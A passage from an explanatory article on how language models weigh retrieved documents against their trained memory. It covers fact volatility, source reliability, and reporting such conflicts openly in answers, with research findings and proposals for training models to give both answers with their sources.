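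| An obscure person's birthplace | 50% | 0% | 19 to 1 for the text | Even |

The model is equally confident about the chief executive and the author, but it should accept a reliable source's correction only for the chief executive. A rule based on confidence alone would treat the two facts the same way. Any system that relies almost entirely on confidence, as TCR seemed to, has this weakness.

Current models don't reliably use this information. Augenstein describes tests in which models followed altered texts less for facts that change over time than for facts that never change, the reverse of what they should do under the formula. This may be because the training data contained several versions of the changing facts, which then compete with the text. Wallat and colleagues found that prompting a model to think about change made it accept more updates, both true and false. Information about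 the source is also easy to fake if it comes from the text itself. A label such as "subject expert" would be more useful if the retrieval software supplied it after checking who published the page.

### Reporting the disagreement

A model's answer can also mention the conflict. It might state that the document names Garman as chief executive, that the training data named Jassy, and that the post may have changed hands. The reader then gets the new name and a reason to trust it if the document is right, and a warning if it is wrong. If the answer gives only one name, the reader has no sign that there is anything to check. This matters most when either name is about equally likely to be correct, or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

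Having a model report conflicts between its memory and the document also has drawbacks. A model with a poor memory would raise many false alarms, and readers would learn to ignore them. Some software needs a single value to pass to the next program, so a note about the conflict would have to go in a separate field. When the conflict is trivial and the source is reliable, the document's answer is enough.

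Models would probably need training to give separate answers from memory and from the context well. On *Task Matters* tasks that called for both answers, models mostly gave only one. Instructions meant to stop silent corrections can also suppress open ones, as happened with Gemma 3. Ye and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Neeman and colleagues that presents an answer from each source and lets the user choose. Developers could also train models on swapped-name passages, rewarding them for giving both answers and correctly stating where each came from. They would still have to find out whether readers who see both answers make better decisions.
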